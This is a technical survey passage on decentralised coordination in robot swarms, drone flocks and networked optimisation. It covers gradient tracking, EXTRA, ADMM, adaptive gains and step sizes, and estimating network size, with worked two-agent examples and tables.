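The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours, without human intervention. The method provably works for a large class of shapes without holes. Small position errors added up, so the finished shapes were somewhat warped and had gaps. Some motors also stalled, and some robots pushed others out of place. A robot cannot sense either fault by itself, but each fault changes the measured distances between neighbours in a predictable way, so the robots can detect it by exchanging messages. A stalled robot can then restart its motors, and a displaced one can recalculate its position.

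The robots moved and corrected errors using only local messages. However, every robot had a complete picture of the target shape and its size from the start, and the seeds gave them all the same coordinate system.

### Drones outdoors

By 2018, companies had flown shows with more than 1,000 drones, but those drones followed programmed paths or central commands. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) describes a flock of 30 quadcopters flown without central control, the largest outdoor flock of this kind up to then. Each drone calculated its movements from its own sensors and its neighbours' messages.

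Their model allows for messages that arrive a second late, by which time a neighbour flying at 8 m/s can be 8 m from its reported position. Drones also need room to brake, so the model allows larger velocity differences between drones that are further apart, as long as they could still brake in time.

The model has many interacting parameters, and the team tuned them by simulated evolution on a supercomputer. Each run tested 15,000 settings on 100 simulated drones and took two to six days. The score, between 0 and 1, combined measures such as speed, shared direction, connectedness and the avoidance of collisions. The team then ran the best settings in 100 new simulations for each speed:

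| Flocking speed | Best score during tuning | Average score in new simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 6 m/s | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 8 m/s | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Drones collided in some of the new simulations, so the team increased the spacing by hand before the real flights. The drones avoided each other as well as walls and obstacles, but the walls and obstacles were virtual and defined by GPS coordinates, according to Vásárhelyi and colleagues' website. The drones therefore relied on satellite positioning, a shared map of the arena, and parameters that a central computer had chosen in advance.

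Several newer experiments also depended on outside positioning. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes flights of ten drones near Bordeaux. The researchers strengthened the alignment rule every minute, which moved the group from loose swarming to flight in a common direction. In another test, they sent an intruder drone towards the middle of the group. The swarm's controller received all positions and velocities from a ground station. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) presents a method for drones without satellite positioning. In its experiments, a tracking system in the room supplied the distances, with added noise, because the small drones could not carry the sensors.

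*Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) describes a test in which three hovering drones switched off satellite positioning and used only their positions relative to each other. They kept their formation and did not collide, but the whole formation drifted 100 m, at up to 7 m/s. Relative positions stay the same when all drones move together, so the drones could not use them to correct the drift. In terms of the Laplacian, the drift is the pattern with eigenvalue 0.

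*Infra-Swarm* (2026) reports an indoor test in which four robots used only their own infrared vision to follow a human-steered leader by Reynolds's three rules. They kept an average distance of 1 m in a 6 by 8 m arena, moving at no more than 0.1 m/s.

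## Minimising a shared cost over a network

A group of radios looking for unused frequencies has a harder task than a flock that needs a common heading. Each radio measures the signals on many channels, with its own noise and fading, and can calculate how badly any proposed set of signal strengths fits its own measurements. The group needs the one set that fits everybody's measurements best. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, use this example to introduce the general problem: minimise

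f(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)

when agent i knows only its own cost fᵢ and can talk only to its neighbours. Most of the theory assumes that the costs are *convex*, meaning that they never curve downwards. Any point where the slopes of all the costs add up to zero is then a minimum of the total. With several variables the slope becomes a list of slopes, the *gradient*.

As the first section showed, average consensus is the special case in which each agent's cost is the squared distance from its own reading rᵢ. If some readings are more reliable, each agent's cost can be given a weight aᵢ, making it aᵢ(x − rᵢ)²/2. The best value is then the sum of all aᵢrᵢ divided by the sum of all aᵢ. The agents can still find it by averaging aᵢrᵢ and aᵢ separately and dividing the first average by the second. Most other costs have no such formula, so the agents have to search for the minimum while they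 average.

Two linked agents are enough to show the difficulty. Agent 1 has the cost x²/2 and agent 2 has (x − 10)²/2, so the total cost is lowest at x = 5. The slopes there are 5 for agent 1 and −5 for agent 2. They cancel in the total, but agent 1 has only its own slope, so it would move towards 0 to reduce its own cost.

### Averaging plus a gradient step

Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*, analysed the simplest method. In every round each agent averages with its neighbours and then takes a small step down its own slope:

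xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − α ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t))

The sum includes the agent itself, ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the agent's cost, and α is the step size. Their analysis covers links that change over time and costs with kinks, such as plain distance. The method is now usually called *decentralised gradient descent*. With Metropolis weights, an agent needs only rung 2 knowledge of the network, but it also needs a suitable α, which the next section covers.

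Let the two agents start at their private optima, 0 and 10, give each other the weight 1/2, and use α = 0.1. Both slopes are zero at first, so the first round only averages and puts both agents at 5, the right answer. In the second round agent 1 steps down its slope of 5 and lands at 4.5, and agent 2 lands at 5.5. They come to rest at 4.55 and 5.45, because there the pull of the average exactly balances the pull of each agent's own cost:

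x₁ = 5 − 0.1x₁, so x₁ = 5/1.1 = 4.55

No choice of starting values avoids this. The agents can all stay at the same value only if the slope of each agent's own cost is zero there, which requires them all to have the same optimum.

Yuan and colleagues give another way to see the error. Decentralised gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on a different cost, namely

f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + (1/2α) Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

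with the last sum over all links. Disagreement is penalised but not forbidden. At 5 and 5 the two agents' total is 25 with no penalty. At 4.55 and 5.45 their private costs add up to 20.7 and the penalty is 2.1, which is cheaper.

A smaller α penalises disagreement more heavily but slows the search. With α = 0.01 the agents stop at 4.95 and 5.05, but if both start at 0, cutting the error of their mean a hundredfold takes 459 rounds, compared with 44 at α = 0.1. Yuan and colleagues prove that for convex costs with limited curvature the remaining error is at most of order α divided by the spectral gap. The network therefore matters a good deal even for two agents. At α = 0.1, if they give each other a weight of only 0.05 instead of 0.5, they stop at 2.5 and 7.5.

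The mean of the two agents' values is correct in this example only because their costs curve equally. If agent 2's cost is three times as steep, the best value is 7.5, but the agents stop at 6.52 and 7.83, so their mean of 7.17 is also wrong.

Agents can reach the exact optimum by reducing the step size over time, for example in proportion to 1/t. In the two-agent example, the error is then about 5/t, so reducing it to 0.05 takes about 100 rounds and reducing it to 0.005 takes about 1,000.

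### Tracking the average gradient

The error would vanish if each agent could follow the average gradient of the whole network, which is zero at the optimum. No agent can see that average, but averaging with neighbours can estimate it. The complication is that the gradients change in every round as the agents move. *Gradient tracking* deals with this by giving each agent a second number yᵢ, its running estimate of the average gradient. It starts at the agent's own gradient, and the updates are:

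xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − α yᵢ(t)

yᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t+1)) − ∇fᵢ(xᵢ(t))

The second line averages the estimates and then adds the change in the agent's own gradient. If the columns of the mixing matrix sum to 1, averaging does not change the total of the estimates. The added terms increase that total by exactly the change in the total gradient. The total of the estimates and the total gradient are equal at the start, so they stay equal in every round.

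Suppose both agents start at 0. Their gradients, and so their first estimates, are 0 and −10. After one round they are at 0 and 1, where their gradients are 0 and −9. Their estimates are now −5 and −4, which have the same sum as the gradients, −9. Agent 1 is still at its own optimum, but because its estimate is −5, it will move up in the next round.

This conservation is also why the method stops only in the right place:

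1. When the values stop changing, so do the gradients, and the second line becomes plain averaging. The estimates can only be at rest if they are all equal to some number c.
2. Adding up the first line over all n agents gives a total that changes by −αnc per round. The values are at rest, so c must be zero.
3. The first line is then also plain averaging, so all the agents hold the same value.
4. The total gradient equals the total of the estimates, which is zero. The common value is therefore the optimum.

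Here are both methods from the starting values 0 and 10, with α = 0.1:

| Round | Gradient descent: agent 1 | agent 2 | Gradient tracking: agent 1 | agent 2 | Agent 1's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4.545 | 5.455 | 4.945 | 5.055 | −0.105 |
| 6 | 4.545 | 5.455 | 4.993 | 5.007 | −0.017 |

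Agents must send two numbers per round instead of one, or two lists if x has many components. As in average consensus, any error that enters the total stays there. If a single corrupted message adds 1 to agent 1's estimate, the two agents eventually agree on 4.5, and neither can detect the error.

**EXTRA** gets the same result with one number per message. Shi, Ling and colleagues (2014), in *EXTRA*, wrote down two successive rounds of decentralised gradient descent, using the matrix W in the later one and (I + W)/2 in the earlier one, and subtracted one from the other. At rest, the two gradient terms cancel, and what remains forces the agents to agree. Adding up all the rounds turns the method into decentralised gradient descent with one extra term for agent i:

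½ Σₛ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ(s) − xᵢ(s))

Here s runs over all earlier rounds except the one just finished. The term accumulates past disagreement. In the example, it grows to 0.5 for agent 1, which cancels the step of 0.1 × 5 that used to pull the agent away from 5.

Shi and colleagues prove that EXTRA reaches an exact optimum for convex costs with limited curvature, using a fixed step that does not depend on the size of the network. If the total cost is also *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, even if the individual costs are not strongly convex. The proof requires symmetric weights, and so two-way links.

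### Local solutions and a memory of disagreement

The memory in EXTRA can also be read as a charge pᵢ per unit of x, so that agent i adds pᵢx to its private cost. With p₁ = −5, agent 1 minimises x²/2 − 5x and chooses 5. With p₂ = 5, agent 2 minimises (x − 10)²/2 + 5x and also chooses 5. With the right charges, every agent's private optimum is the common optimum. These charges add up to zero because each one cancels the slope of an agent's original cost at the common optimum, where the slopes add up to zero. Searching for the charges instead of x is called solving the *dual* problem.

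Agents can find the charges using only their disagreements with their neighbours. An agent's charge rises when its value is above its neighbours' values, which discourages high values, and falls when its value is below them. Each link adds as much to the charge at one end as it subtracts at the other, so the charges sum to zero throughout. *A Unification and Generalization of Exact Distributed First Order Methods* (2017) describes EXTRA as a method of this family that updates values and charges together.

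The *alternating direction method of multipliers*, or ADMM, is the best-known dual method. In a common version for networks, agents start with pᵢ = 0 and repeat these steps:

1. Agent i solves a small problem of its own. Its new value is the x that minimises fᵢ(x) + pᵢx + c Σⱼ (x − mᵢⱼ)², where mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between its own last value and neighbour j's.
2. It sends the new value to its neighbours and receives theirs.
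3. It adds c times the sum of its differences from the neighbours' new values to pᵢ.

The squared term in the first step keeps the agent from jumping too far from its neighbours while the charges are still wrong. With c = 0.5 and the usual start at 0 and 10, the two agents proceed as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | p₁ | p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6.25 | −3.75 | 3.75 |
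| 3 | 4.38 | 5.63 | −4.38 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 5.31 | −4.69 | 4.69 |

The error halves in every round. An agent needs its neighbours' values and the constant c, which all agents must share, so the method is on rung 1. For convex costs and two-way links, any positive c leads to the optimum, although a bad choice makes the method slow. In the first step of every round, ADMM solves a complete minimisation, whereas a gradient step evaluates one slope. The minimisation is easy for quadratic costs but can take much more computation for others. ADMM comes up again in the section on how well language-model agents coordinate, because researchers have trained such agents to run it.

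### What the network costs

Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal algorithms for smooth and strongly convex distributed optimization in networks*, asked how fast any method of this kind can be. Two quantities matter. One is the *condition number* κ, the largest curvature of the costs divided by the smallest. A cost with κ = 1 is a round bowl, and one with κ = 100 is a long narrow valley in which gradient steps make slow progress. The other is a ratio of Laplacian eigenvalues, γ = λ₂/λₙ, which is the inverse of the ratio that limited delays and synchronisation in the section on network structure. If one gradient takes one unit of time and one message takes τ, the time to reach an accuracy ε is at least of order

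√κ (1 + τ/√γ) ln(1/ε)

The proof uses a cost in many variables that is known to be hard for a single computer to minimise. If all the variables begin at zero, each gradient step can make only one more of them nonzero, in a fixed order. Scaman and colleagues split this cost between agents at opposite ends of a line so that the two ends must take turns making variables nonzero. After each step, the updated values must travel the length of the line before the next step is possible.

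They also give a method that matches the bound. It adds momentum to the dual method of the previous subsection, as Olshevsky did for averaging, and runs several rounds of averaging per gradient when messages take little time. The agents must know κ and the Laplacian eigenvalues to set the step size and momentum, so the method is on rung 4.

Ignoring constants, the formula gives √κ gradients and √(κ/γ) rounds of messages each time the error shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7). With κ = 100, that is ten gradients on any network. The number of rounds is about 320 on a ring of 100 agents, where 1/γ is 1,014, and about 37 on a random network where each agent has four neighbours and 1/γ is about 14.

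γ is not always the right measure. On a star of 100 agents, 1/√γ is 10 although no two agents are more than two hops apart. If one agent acts as a master and adds up the gradients by the tree scheme from the first section, the time grows with the diameter instead of 1/√γ. Scaman and colleagues list what this costs in robustness: a failed master stops everything, the tree has to exist beforehand, and every round waits for the slowest agent.

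A master has a second advantage. Its speed depends on the condition number of the total cost, whereas the bound for decentralised methods uses that of the individual costs, which can be much larger. In one example, agent 1's cost is x² for negative x and zero for positive x, and agent 2's is the reverse. The total cost is x², whose condition number κ is 1, but each individual cost is flat on one side, so its condition number is infinite.

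*Optimal Algorithms for Distributed Optimization* (2017) gives optimal bounds for costs that have unbounded curvature, are not strongly convex, or both. For costs with kinks, such as the one minimised to find a median, Scaman, Bach and colleagues (2018) found in *Optimal Algorithms for Non-Smooth Distributed Optimization in Networks* that the network matters less, because it affects only a part of the error that falls as 1/t, while the main part falls as 1/√t.

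### Noisy gradients and the gain from more agents

So far every agent could calculate its gradient exactly. An agent that learns from data usually estimates its gradient from a small random sample, which adds noise with variance σ². Averaging over more agents should reduce the effect of this noise. If n agents each take K noisy gradients and average perfectly, they have nK samples in total. For strongly convex costs, the expected squared error then falls as σ²/(nK), so doubling the number of agents halves it.

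On a network there is a second error term, which falls faster, as 1/K², but is multiplied by a factor that depends on the links. The benefit of extra agents does not appear until K is large enough for the first term to dominate. Alghunaim, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *On the Spectral Dependence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Tracking*, show how much the exact form of this factor matters. With ten agents and a spectral gap of 0.001, the benefit appears after roughly 10,000 rounds if the factor is 1 over the gap, but after roughly ten billion if it is 1 over the gap cubed, as in earlier general bounds for gradient tracking.

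They then asked whether the cube is real or only a product of loose proofs, and found that it is real. Their example has two agents with identical quadratic costs. Each agent gives most of the weight to the other's value and very little to its own, so the two almost swap values in every round. The mixing matrix has the eigenvalues 1 and −λ, with λ close to 1, and the spectral gap is Δ = 1 − λ. For sufficiently small steps, the mean squared disagreement in the long run lies between

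α²σ²/(9Δ³) and 2α²σ²/Δ³

so a gap ten times smaller makes it about a thousand times larger. In 4,000 simulated runs per setting, the average disagreement was within 0.6% of their exact formula.

The cause is how gradient tracking handles noise. An error in one gradient enters the estimate yᵢ with a plus sign and, one round later, with a minus sign, when the agent subtracts its old gradient. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, the error has hardly changed in between, so the two nearly cancel. If it is close to −1, the swap has reversed the error's sign, so the two add up. The remaining error in the estimates then keeps flipping sign in step with the values and pushes them further apart in every round. For small steps, an error ε in the difference between the agents' gradients never moves their values apart by more than 0.9αε if the eigenvalue is 0.9. If it is −0.9, the effect grows for about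 nine more rounds and reaches 7αε.

Alghunaim and colleagues add up the squares of these effects over all later rounds. For an eigenvalue z the sum is 2z²(1 − z)²/(1 − z²)³, which gives:

| Eigenvalue | Noise gain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 25 |
| −0.9 | 853 |
| −0.99 | 985,000 |

In gradient tracking, the noise gain grows in proportion to 1 over the distance as an eigenvalue of the mixing matrix approaches 1, and to 1 over the distance cubed as it approaches −1. The spectral gap treats both ends of the spectrum alike, so it is a poor guide to this noise. In decentralised gradient descent, noise near −1 grows only in proportion to 1 over the distance. Gradient tracking can therefore amplify noise more, although it removes the error floor.

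Metropolis weights don't always prevent the problem. If 100 agents form two groups of 50, and every agent is linked to all 50 agents in the other group and none in its own, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.96 and its gain is about 15,600. But the noise depends on the average gain over all 100 eigenvalues, and only this one has a large gain, so the average is about 156.

When links are two-way, a simple remedy is to replace W with (W + I)/2. Each agent can do this without knowing the graph, by halving the weights it gives to its neighbours and keeping the rest for itself. An eigenvalue of −0.99 becomes 0.005, whose gain is negligible. The distance of the other eigenvalues from 1 shrinks by at most half, so the gain of those near 1 rises by a factor of about two. The number of rounds before extra agents help is then at most of order nκ divided by the distance of the second-largest eigenvalue from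 1, apart from logarithmic factors.

Suppose the group computes S noisy gradients in total. With more agents, each computes fewer gradients, so the work finishes sooner but there are fewer rounds in which to agree. In *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks*, Kluger, Attia and Koren (2026) calculated how many agents can share the work before accuracy suffers. The best earlier guarantee was ρ√S agents, where ρ is the distance of the second eigenvalue from 1. Their method reaches √ρ · S^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method of the usual type can do better. For 100 million gradients and ρ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this raises the number of agents from 100 to 100,000.

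In this method, the agents take gradients at one point while averaging their copies of the next point, with momentum to speed up the averaging. The gradients are therefore one step out of date, and a correction to the momentum compensates for this. Eigenvalues near −1 do no harm here, even in the extreme case of two agents that swap values completely. However, the agents need settings that depend on ρ, which is rung 4 knowledge. For strongly convex costs, *Accelerated Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent for Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) describes a method for noisy gradients whose communication grows only with the square roots of κ and of 1 over the spectral gap. Scaman and colleagues found the same kind of dependence for exact gradients.

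When gradient noise comes from sampling a fixed data set, agents can remove it by storing old gradients and using them to correct new samples. The noise then fades as the agents approach the optimum. Chen and colleagues report that, for strongly convex costs, gradient tracking with these corrections converges to the exact optimum with a fixed step size, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

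The step size α scales down noise in the gradients but not noise in the messages. If message noise in decentralised gradient descent gives each of the two agents an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every round, their mean varies around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.16 when α is 0.1 and 0.50 when α is 0.01. The mean varies more with the smaller step because only the gradient pulls it back towards 5, and a smaller α weakens that pull. As in plain averaging, gradually reducing the weight on the neighbours helps, provided α also shrinks, but according to Chen and colleagues the squared error then falls only as 1/√t instead of 1/t.

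### Non-convex costs and one-way links

Neural networks have costs with many valleys, so a point where the total slope is zero may not be a minimum. Averaging can even move agents away from a minimum. Suppose two agents share the cost (x² − 1)², which is lowest at −1 and 1, and one agent starts at each of these points. One round of equal averaging moves both to 0, the top of the hill between the valleys. The slope at 0 is also zero, so decentralised gradient descent leaves them there.

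Guarantees for non-convex costs are therefore weaker. *Convergence Analysis of EXTRA in Non-convex Distributed Optimization* (2025) proves that EXTRA brings the agents to a common point where the total slope is zero, although the error no longer shrinks by a constant factor per round. It also proves that EXTRA avoids points like the top of the hill, where the cost curves downwards in some direction. Results of this kind exclude a few exceptional starting points, such as the perfectly symmetric one above. They do not establish which valley the agents will reach or how deep it is.

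One-way links cause problems even for convex costs, because they make it harder for agents to choose weights whose rows and columns both sum to 1. If only the rows sum to 1, decentralised gradient descent with shrinking steps minimises the wrong total, with each cost weighted by its agent's influence. Under the plain-mean rule, the line of four agents from the section on averaging would minimise 0.2f₁ + 0.3f₂ + 0.3f₃ + 0.2f₄.

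Gradient tracking avoids this problem because its two averaging steps have different requirements. The values only have to agree, so it is enough that each agent's own weights sum to 1. The estimates have to keep their total, so each agent must split its whole estimate among itself and its listeners. A method known as AB or *Push-Pull* therefore uses two mixing matrices, one for the values and one for the estimates. If the agents come to rest, the estimates are fixed positive shares of their total, so they all have the same sign. Nonzero estimates would then push every value in the same direction, and the values could not stay at rest. The estimates must therefore be zero, so the agents agree and the total gradient is zero, as before.

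Another method, *Push-DIGing*, combines gradient tracking with the correction from push-sum. According to Chen and colleagues, both methods reach the exact optimum with a fixed step size, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round when the costs are strongly convex and have limited curvature. Push-DIGing also works when the links change over time. Like push-sum, both methods require each agent to know how many others receive its messages.

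## Choosing gains and step sizes without knowing the network

The two linked agents of the previous section reached the optimum by gradient tracking with a step size of 0.1. With their weights of 1/2, any step below 0.5 works. If they give each other the weight 0.95 and keep only 0.05 for themselves, the limit falls to 0.005. With a step of 0.1, the gap between them then grows by a factor of about 1.4 per round. When all costs have the same curvature L and links are two-way, gradient tracking works only if

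α < (1 + λ)²/(2L)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. In a large network no agent can work out λ, because it depends on every link. Halving the weights on neighbours, as in the previous section, makes λ at least 0, so any step below 1/(2L) is then safe. But if the costs differ, no agent knows a safe value of L either. Ghaderyan and Werner (2025), in *AdGT*, point out that a fixed common step must suit the agent whose cost curves most, so a few steep costs can slow the whole network.

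Many methods in which agents talk only to their neighbours depend on a global number in this way. Someone has to supply it, often by trial and error. The defences in the next section also depend on a bound on how many agents are bad.

### Gains that rise until the agents agree

A *coupling gain* is the factor by which an agent multiplies its differences from its neighbours before it reacts to them. Agents whose values change only through averaging agree at any positive gain, if they act continuously and without delay. Vehicles and machines also move by themselves. Suppose that each agent's value grows at a rate a unless the agent acts:

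dxᵢ/dt = a xᵢ − c Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The differences between agents also grow at rate a, while the coupling shrinks the most persistent pattern of disagreement at rate cλ₂. The agents therefore agree only if c is above a/λ₂. For 100 agents, this threshold is a on a star network and 253a on a ring.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2011), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Systems with General Linear and Lipschitz Nonlinear Dynamics*, let each pair of neighbours find its own gain. For agents with a single value, their law is

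dcᵢⱼ/dt = κ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where cᵢⱼ is the gain on the link between i and j, and κ sets how fast it adapts. The gain rises as long as the two ends differ and stops rising when they agree.

Suppose two agents with a = 0.5 start 1 apart, with a gain of 0 and κ = 1. They need a gain above 0.25. The gap first widens to 1.06, then starts to close as the gain passes 0.25, and the gain settles at exactly 1. To see why it must settle, let d be the gap and c\* any number above 0.25, and consider

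V = d²/2 + (c − c\*)²/κ

The first term changes at the rate (a − 2c)d² and the second at the rate 2(c − c\*)d². The actual gain c cancels out, so V changes at the rate (a − 2c\*)d², which is never positive. The rest follows in three steps:

1. V never rises, so c cannot grow without limit.
2. c never falls, because its rate of change is a square. A quantity that only rises and has a limit settles.
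3. The total rise of c is κ times the sum of d² over all time. That sum is therefore finite, and the gap must fade to zero.

No agent needs to know c\*, which appears only in the proof. Li and colleagues use the same argument for any connected network with two-way links. Their agents are on rung 1, but they must all have the same dynamics and know them. Both ends of a link must also start with the same gain and κ. The companion paper, *Distributed Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems with Adaptive Dynamic Protocols*, also gives a version with one gain per agent instead of one per link.

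The drawback is that the gain often ends up much too high. If the two agents start 10 apart instead of 1, the gain rises to 7.3, 29 times what they need, and stays there. For plain averaging, the gain multiplies every eigenvalue of the Laplacian, so a gain 29 times higher makes the tolerable delay 29 times shorter.

One-way links break the proof, because the changes at the two ends of a link no longer match. Hou, Zong and He (2026), in *Fully distributed consensus control for stochastic multi-agent systems*, handle this case with a second term that reacts immediately. Let ξᵢ be the sum of agent i's differences from the agents it hears. For single values, and leaving out constants, agent i applies the correction

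−(cᵢ + ξᵢ²) ξᵢ, with dcᵢ/dt = ξᵢ²

The gain cᵢ builds up slowly, while ξᵢ² is large whenever the current disagreement is large. The agents reach agreement if at least one of them has a path to all the others. The proof separates a leading group, whose members can all reach one another, from the followers. The leaders' disagreement fades regardless of what the followers do, and the proof treats the remaining disagreement among the leaders as a disturbance to the followers.

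Hou and colleagues also allow random disturbances, but only mild ones. Each disturbance is proportional to the agent's own state, and the same random signal affects all agents, so its effect on their differences disappears as they agree. Persistent measurement noise is harder to handle, because the agents never quite agree and the gains keep growing. *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cao and Yin, 2026) describes this problem for a similar law and adds a leak term, −σcᵢ, that pulls the gain back down. Gains and errors then stay bounded, but the errors no longer go to zero.

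### Step sizes from local slopes

In optimisation, agents can avoid relying on global parameters by shrinking their steps over time, but they then converge slowly. Newer methods keep the steps large by testing or measuring the curvature of the cost functions as they run.

Chen, Kuruzov and colleagues (2025), in *A Parameter-free Decentralized Algorithm for Composite Convex Optimization*, use *backtracking*. In each round, every agent does the following:

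1. It takes the last step size α and calculates the point x′ to which it would move from its present point x.
2. It checks whether fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) + ∇fᵢ(x)(x′ − x) + (δ/2α)(x′ − x)², where δ is a fixed number no larger than 1.
3. If the check fails, it reduces α and tries again.
4. When all agents have passed, they all adopt the smallest α that any of them found.

For the cost 3x², whose curvature is 6, and δ = 1, the check passes if α is at most 1/6. An agent that starts with α = 1 and halves it until the check passes stops at α = 0.125. The agent can do this alone, but it has to evaluate its cost several times.

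The last step involves the whole network. The paper suggests that agents send their long lists of numbers by WiFi and the step sizes by LoRa, a slow long-range radio that reaches everyone in one hop. Without such a radio, 100 agents on a ring need 50 rounds to find the smallest α, and they need a bound on the network's diameter to know that they have found it. This puts the method back on rung 3. *An Accelerated Primal Dual Algorithm with Backtracking for Decentralized Constrained Optimization* (Xu, Aybat and Gürbüzbalaban, 2025) also assumes long-range radio, and its method lets each agent have private constraints on the solution.

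*Adaptive Decentralized Composite Optimization via Three-Operator Splitting* (2026) includes a version in which agents take the minimum only over their neighbourhood. This can weaken the guarantees. Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier method with the same two options, the proof for the neighbours-only version requires the agents' values to stay bounded.

*Measuring curvature* avoids the repeated evaluations. If an agent moves from 2 to 3 and its slope rises from 4 to 10, the curvature over that stretch is 6. Chen, Kuruzov and Scutari (2026), in *A Line-search-free Method for Adaptive Decentralized Optimization*, build this into a dual method, with a number σ that sets how fast the agents' charges change. The classical condition for methods of this kind is

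αL/2 + σα²(1 − λ) < 1

with λ again the smallest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. The paper proves convergence under a condition without λ:

α ≤ 1/(√(L² + 2σ) + L)

This does not allow larger steps for the same L. With L = 1 and σ = 1, the new limit is 0.37, while the classical condition allows 0.59 even if agents assume the worst case, λ = −1. The advantage is that the proof still holds when the measured curvature replaces L in every round. In the example above, with σ = 1, the step is 0.08 while the curvature is 6, and it can grow again where the cost is flatter.

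The network still determines the speed. For strongly convex costs, the number of rounds grows with the inverse of the gap between the second-largest eigenvalue and 1. For 100 agents, this inverse is about 80 times larger on the ring than on the random network where each agent has four neighbours. The agents no longer need to know the gap, but they still have to wait for information to cross the ring.

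AdGT, the method of Ghaderyan and Werner, lets every agent in gradient tracking have its own step:

αᵢ(t+1) = min{ 1/(2γLᵢ), √(1 + θᵢ) αᵢ(t) }

Here Lᵢ is the curvature that agent i has just measured, and θᵢ is the ratio of its last two steps. The second term limits how fast the step can grow. After two steps of 0.1, for example, the next can be at most 0.14. The method helps most when only a few agents have steep costs, because the others no longer have to take equally small steps.

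All agents must share the safety factor γ, however, and the value they need can depend on the network. For example, if two agents have equal quadratic costs and their weight matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of −0.9, their steps settle at 1/(2γL), but the method is stable only for steps below 0.21/L. So γ must be above 2.4, and with γ = 1 the values diverge. Ghaderyan and Werner used one γ across all the networks they tested, which suggests that the problem is rare with ordinary weights.

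Fainman and Vlaski (2025), in *Graph-Aware Learning Rates for Decentralized Optimization*, instead look for the steps that would bring the whole group closest to the optimum in the next round. For a single agent, this gives Polyak's rule, which divides the gap between the objective and its minimum by the squared slope. For the objective x²/2 at x = 10, the step is 50/100 = 0.5. On a network, each agent's best step also depends on the slopes and steps of agents up to two hops away, and the agent can approximate this step with a few extra exchanges. In a simulation with eight agents, the rule performed about as well as the best hand-tuned step.

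| Rule | What agents still need | Extra cost per round | Proven convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking with a common step | Radio that reaches everyone, or a bound on the diameter | Repeated evaluations of the cost | Error falls as 1/t for convex costs |
| Measured curvature | A shared σ | One number per agent, averaged over the network or sent to neighbours | As above; by a constant factor per round if strongly convex |
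| AdGT | A shared γ | None | By a constant factor per round, for strongly convex costs only |
| Graph-aware Polyak rule | The cost at the optimum | Two exchanges of vectors per pass, with one or two passes | None, simulation only |

Models with more parameters than data points can often meet the last rule's requirement, because they can fit the data perfectly and the cost at the optimum is then zero.

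### Estimating the missing number

Agents can also try to measure the global number itself. A simple method estimates the number of agents, n, without names or a leader. Each agent draws K random numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In every round, it sends its list to its neighbours and keeps the smallest number it has seen in each position. The minimum of n such draws is exponentially distributed with mean 1/n, so small minima indicate many agents. Each agent estimates n as K − 1 divided by the sum of its K minima.

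Suppose the three sensors in a line draw four numbers each:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 2.05 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.72 | 0.64 |
| C | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The minima add up to 0.95, so the estimate is 3/0.95 = 3.2, which is closer than four draws usually give. With K draws the typical error is 1/√(K − 2), which is 71% for four draws, about 10% for 100 and 1% for about 10,000. *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms* (2011) describes the method as fast rather than accurate. *Randomization and quantization for average consensus* (2018) bounds the probability that the average of the minima is off by a fraction e or more by 2exp(−Ke²/3). To keep the probability of a 10% error below 5%, this bound requires 1,107 draws, although about 400 are enough.

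Baquero, Almeida and colleagues explain in *Extrema Propagation* that the main difficulty in computing sums over a network is that agents may count the same value more than once. Taking minima avoids this, because hearing a number twice does not change the minimum. The minima also reach every agent in as many rounds as the network's diameter, so a ring of 100 agents needs 50 rounds instead of the thousands that averaging takes. *Fast Distributed Algorithms for Computing Separable Functions* uses the same idea for any sum of positive numbers. An agent with the value y draws from a distribution with mean 1/y, and the total can be estimated from the minima. However, a single agent can make the network seem arbitrarily large by reporting minima near zero.

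A running minimum never rises, so the estimate stays too high after agents leave. *Dynamic Max-Consensus and Size Estimation of Anonymous Multi-Agent Networks* (2020) tracks the size of a changing network without restarting. It uses maxima of draws between 0 and 1, which carry the same information. In one version, each agent slightly lowers the maximum before passing it on, so a number drawn by an agent that has left gradually shrinks. This adds an error that grows with the network's diameter, and changes to the network must be far enough apart for the estimate to catch up.

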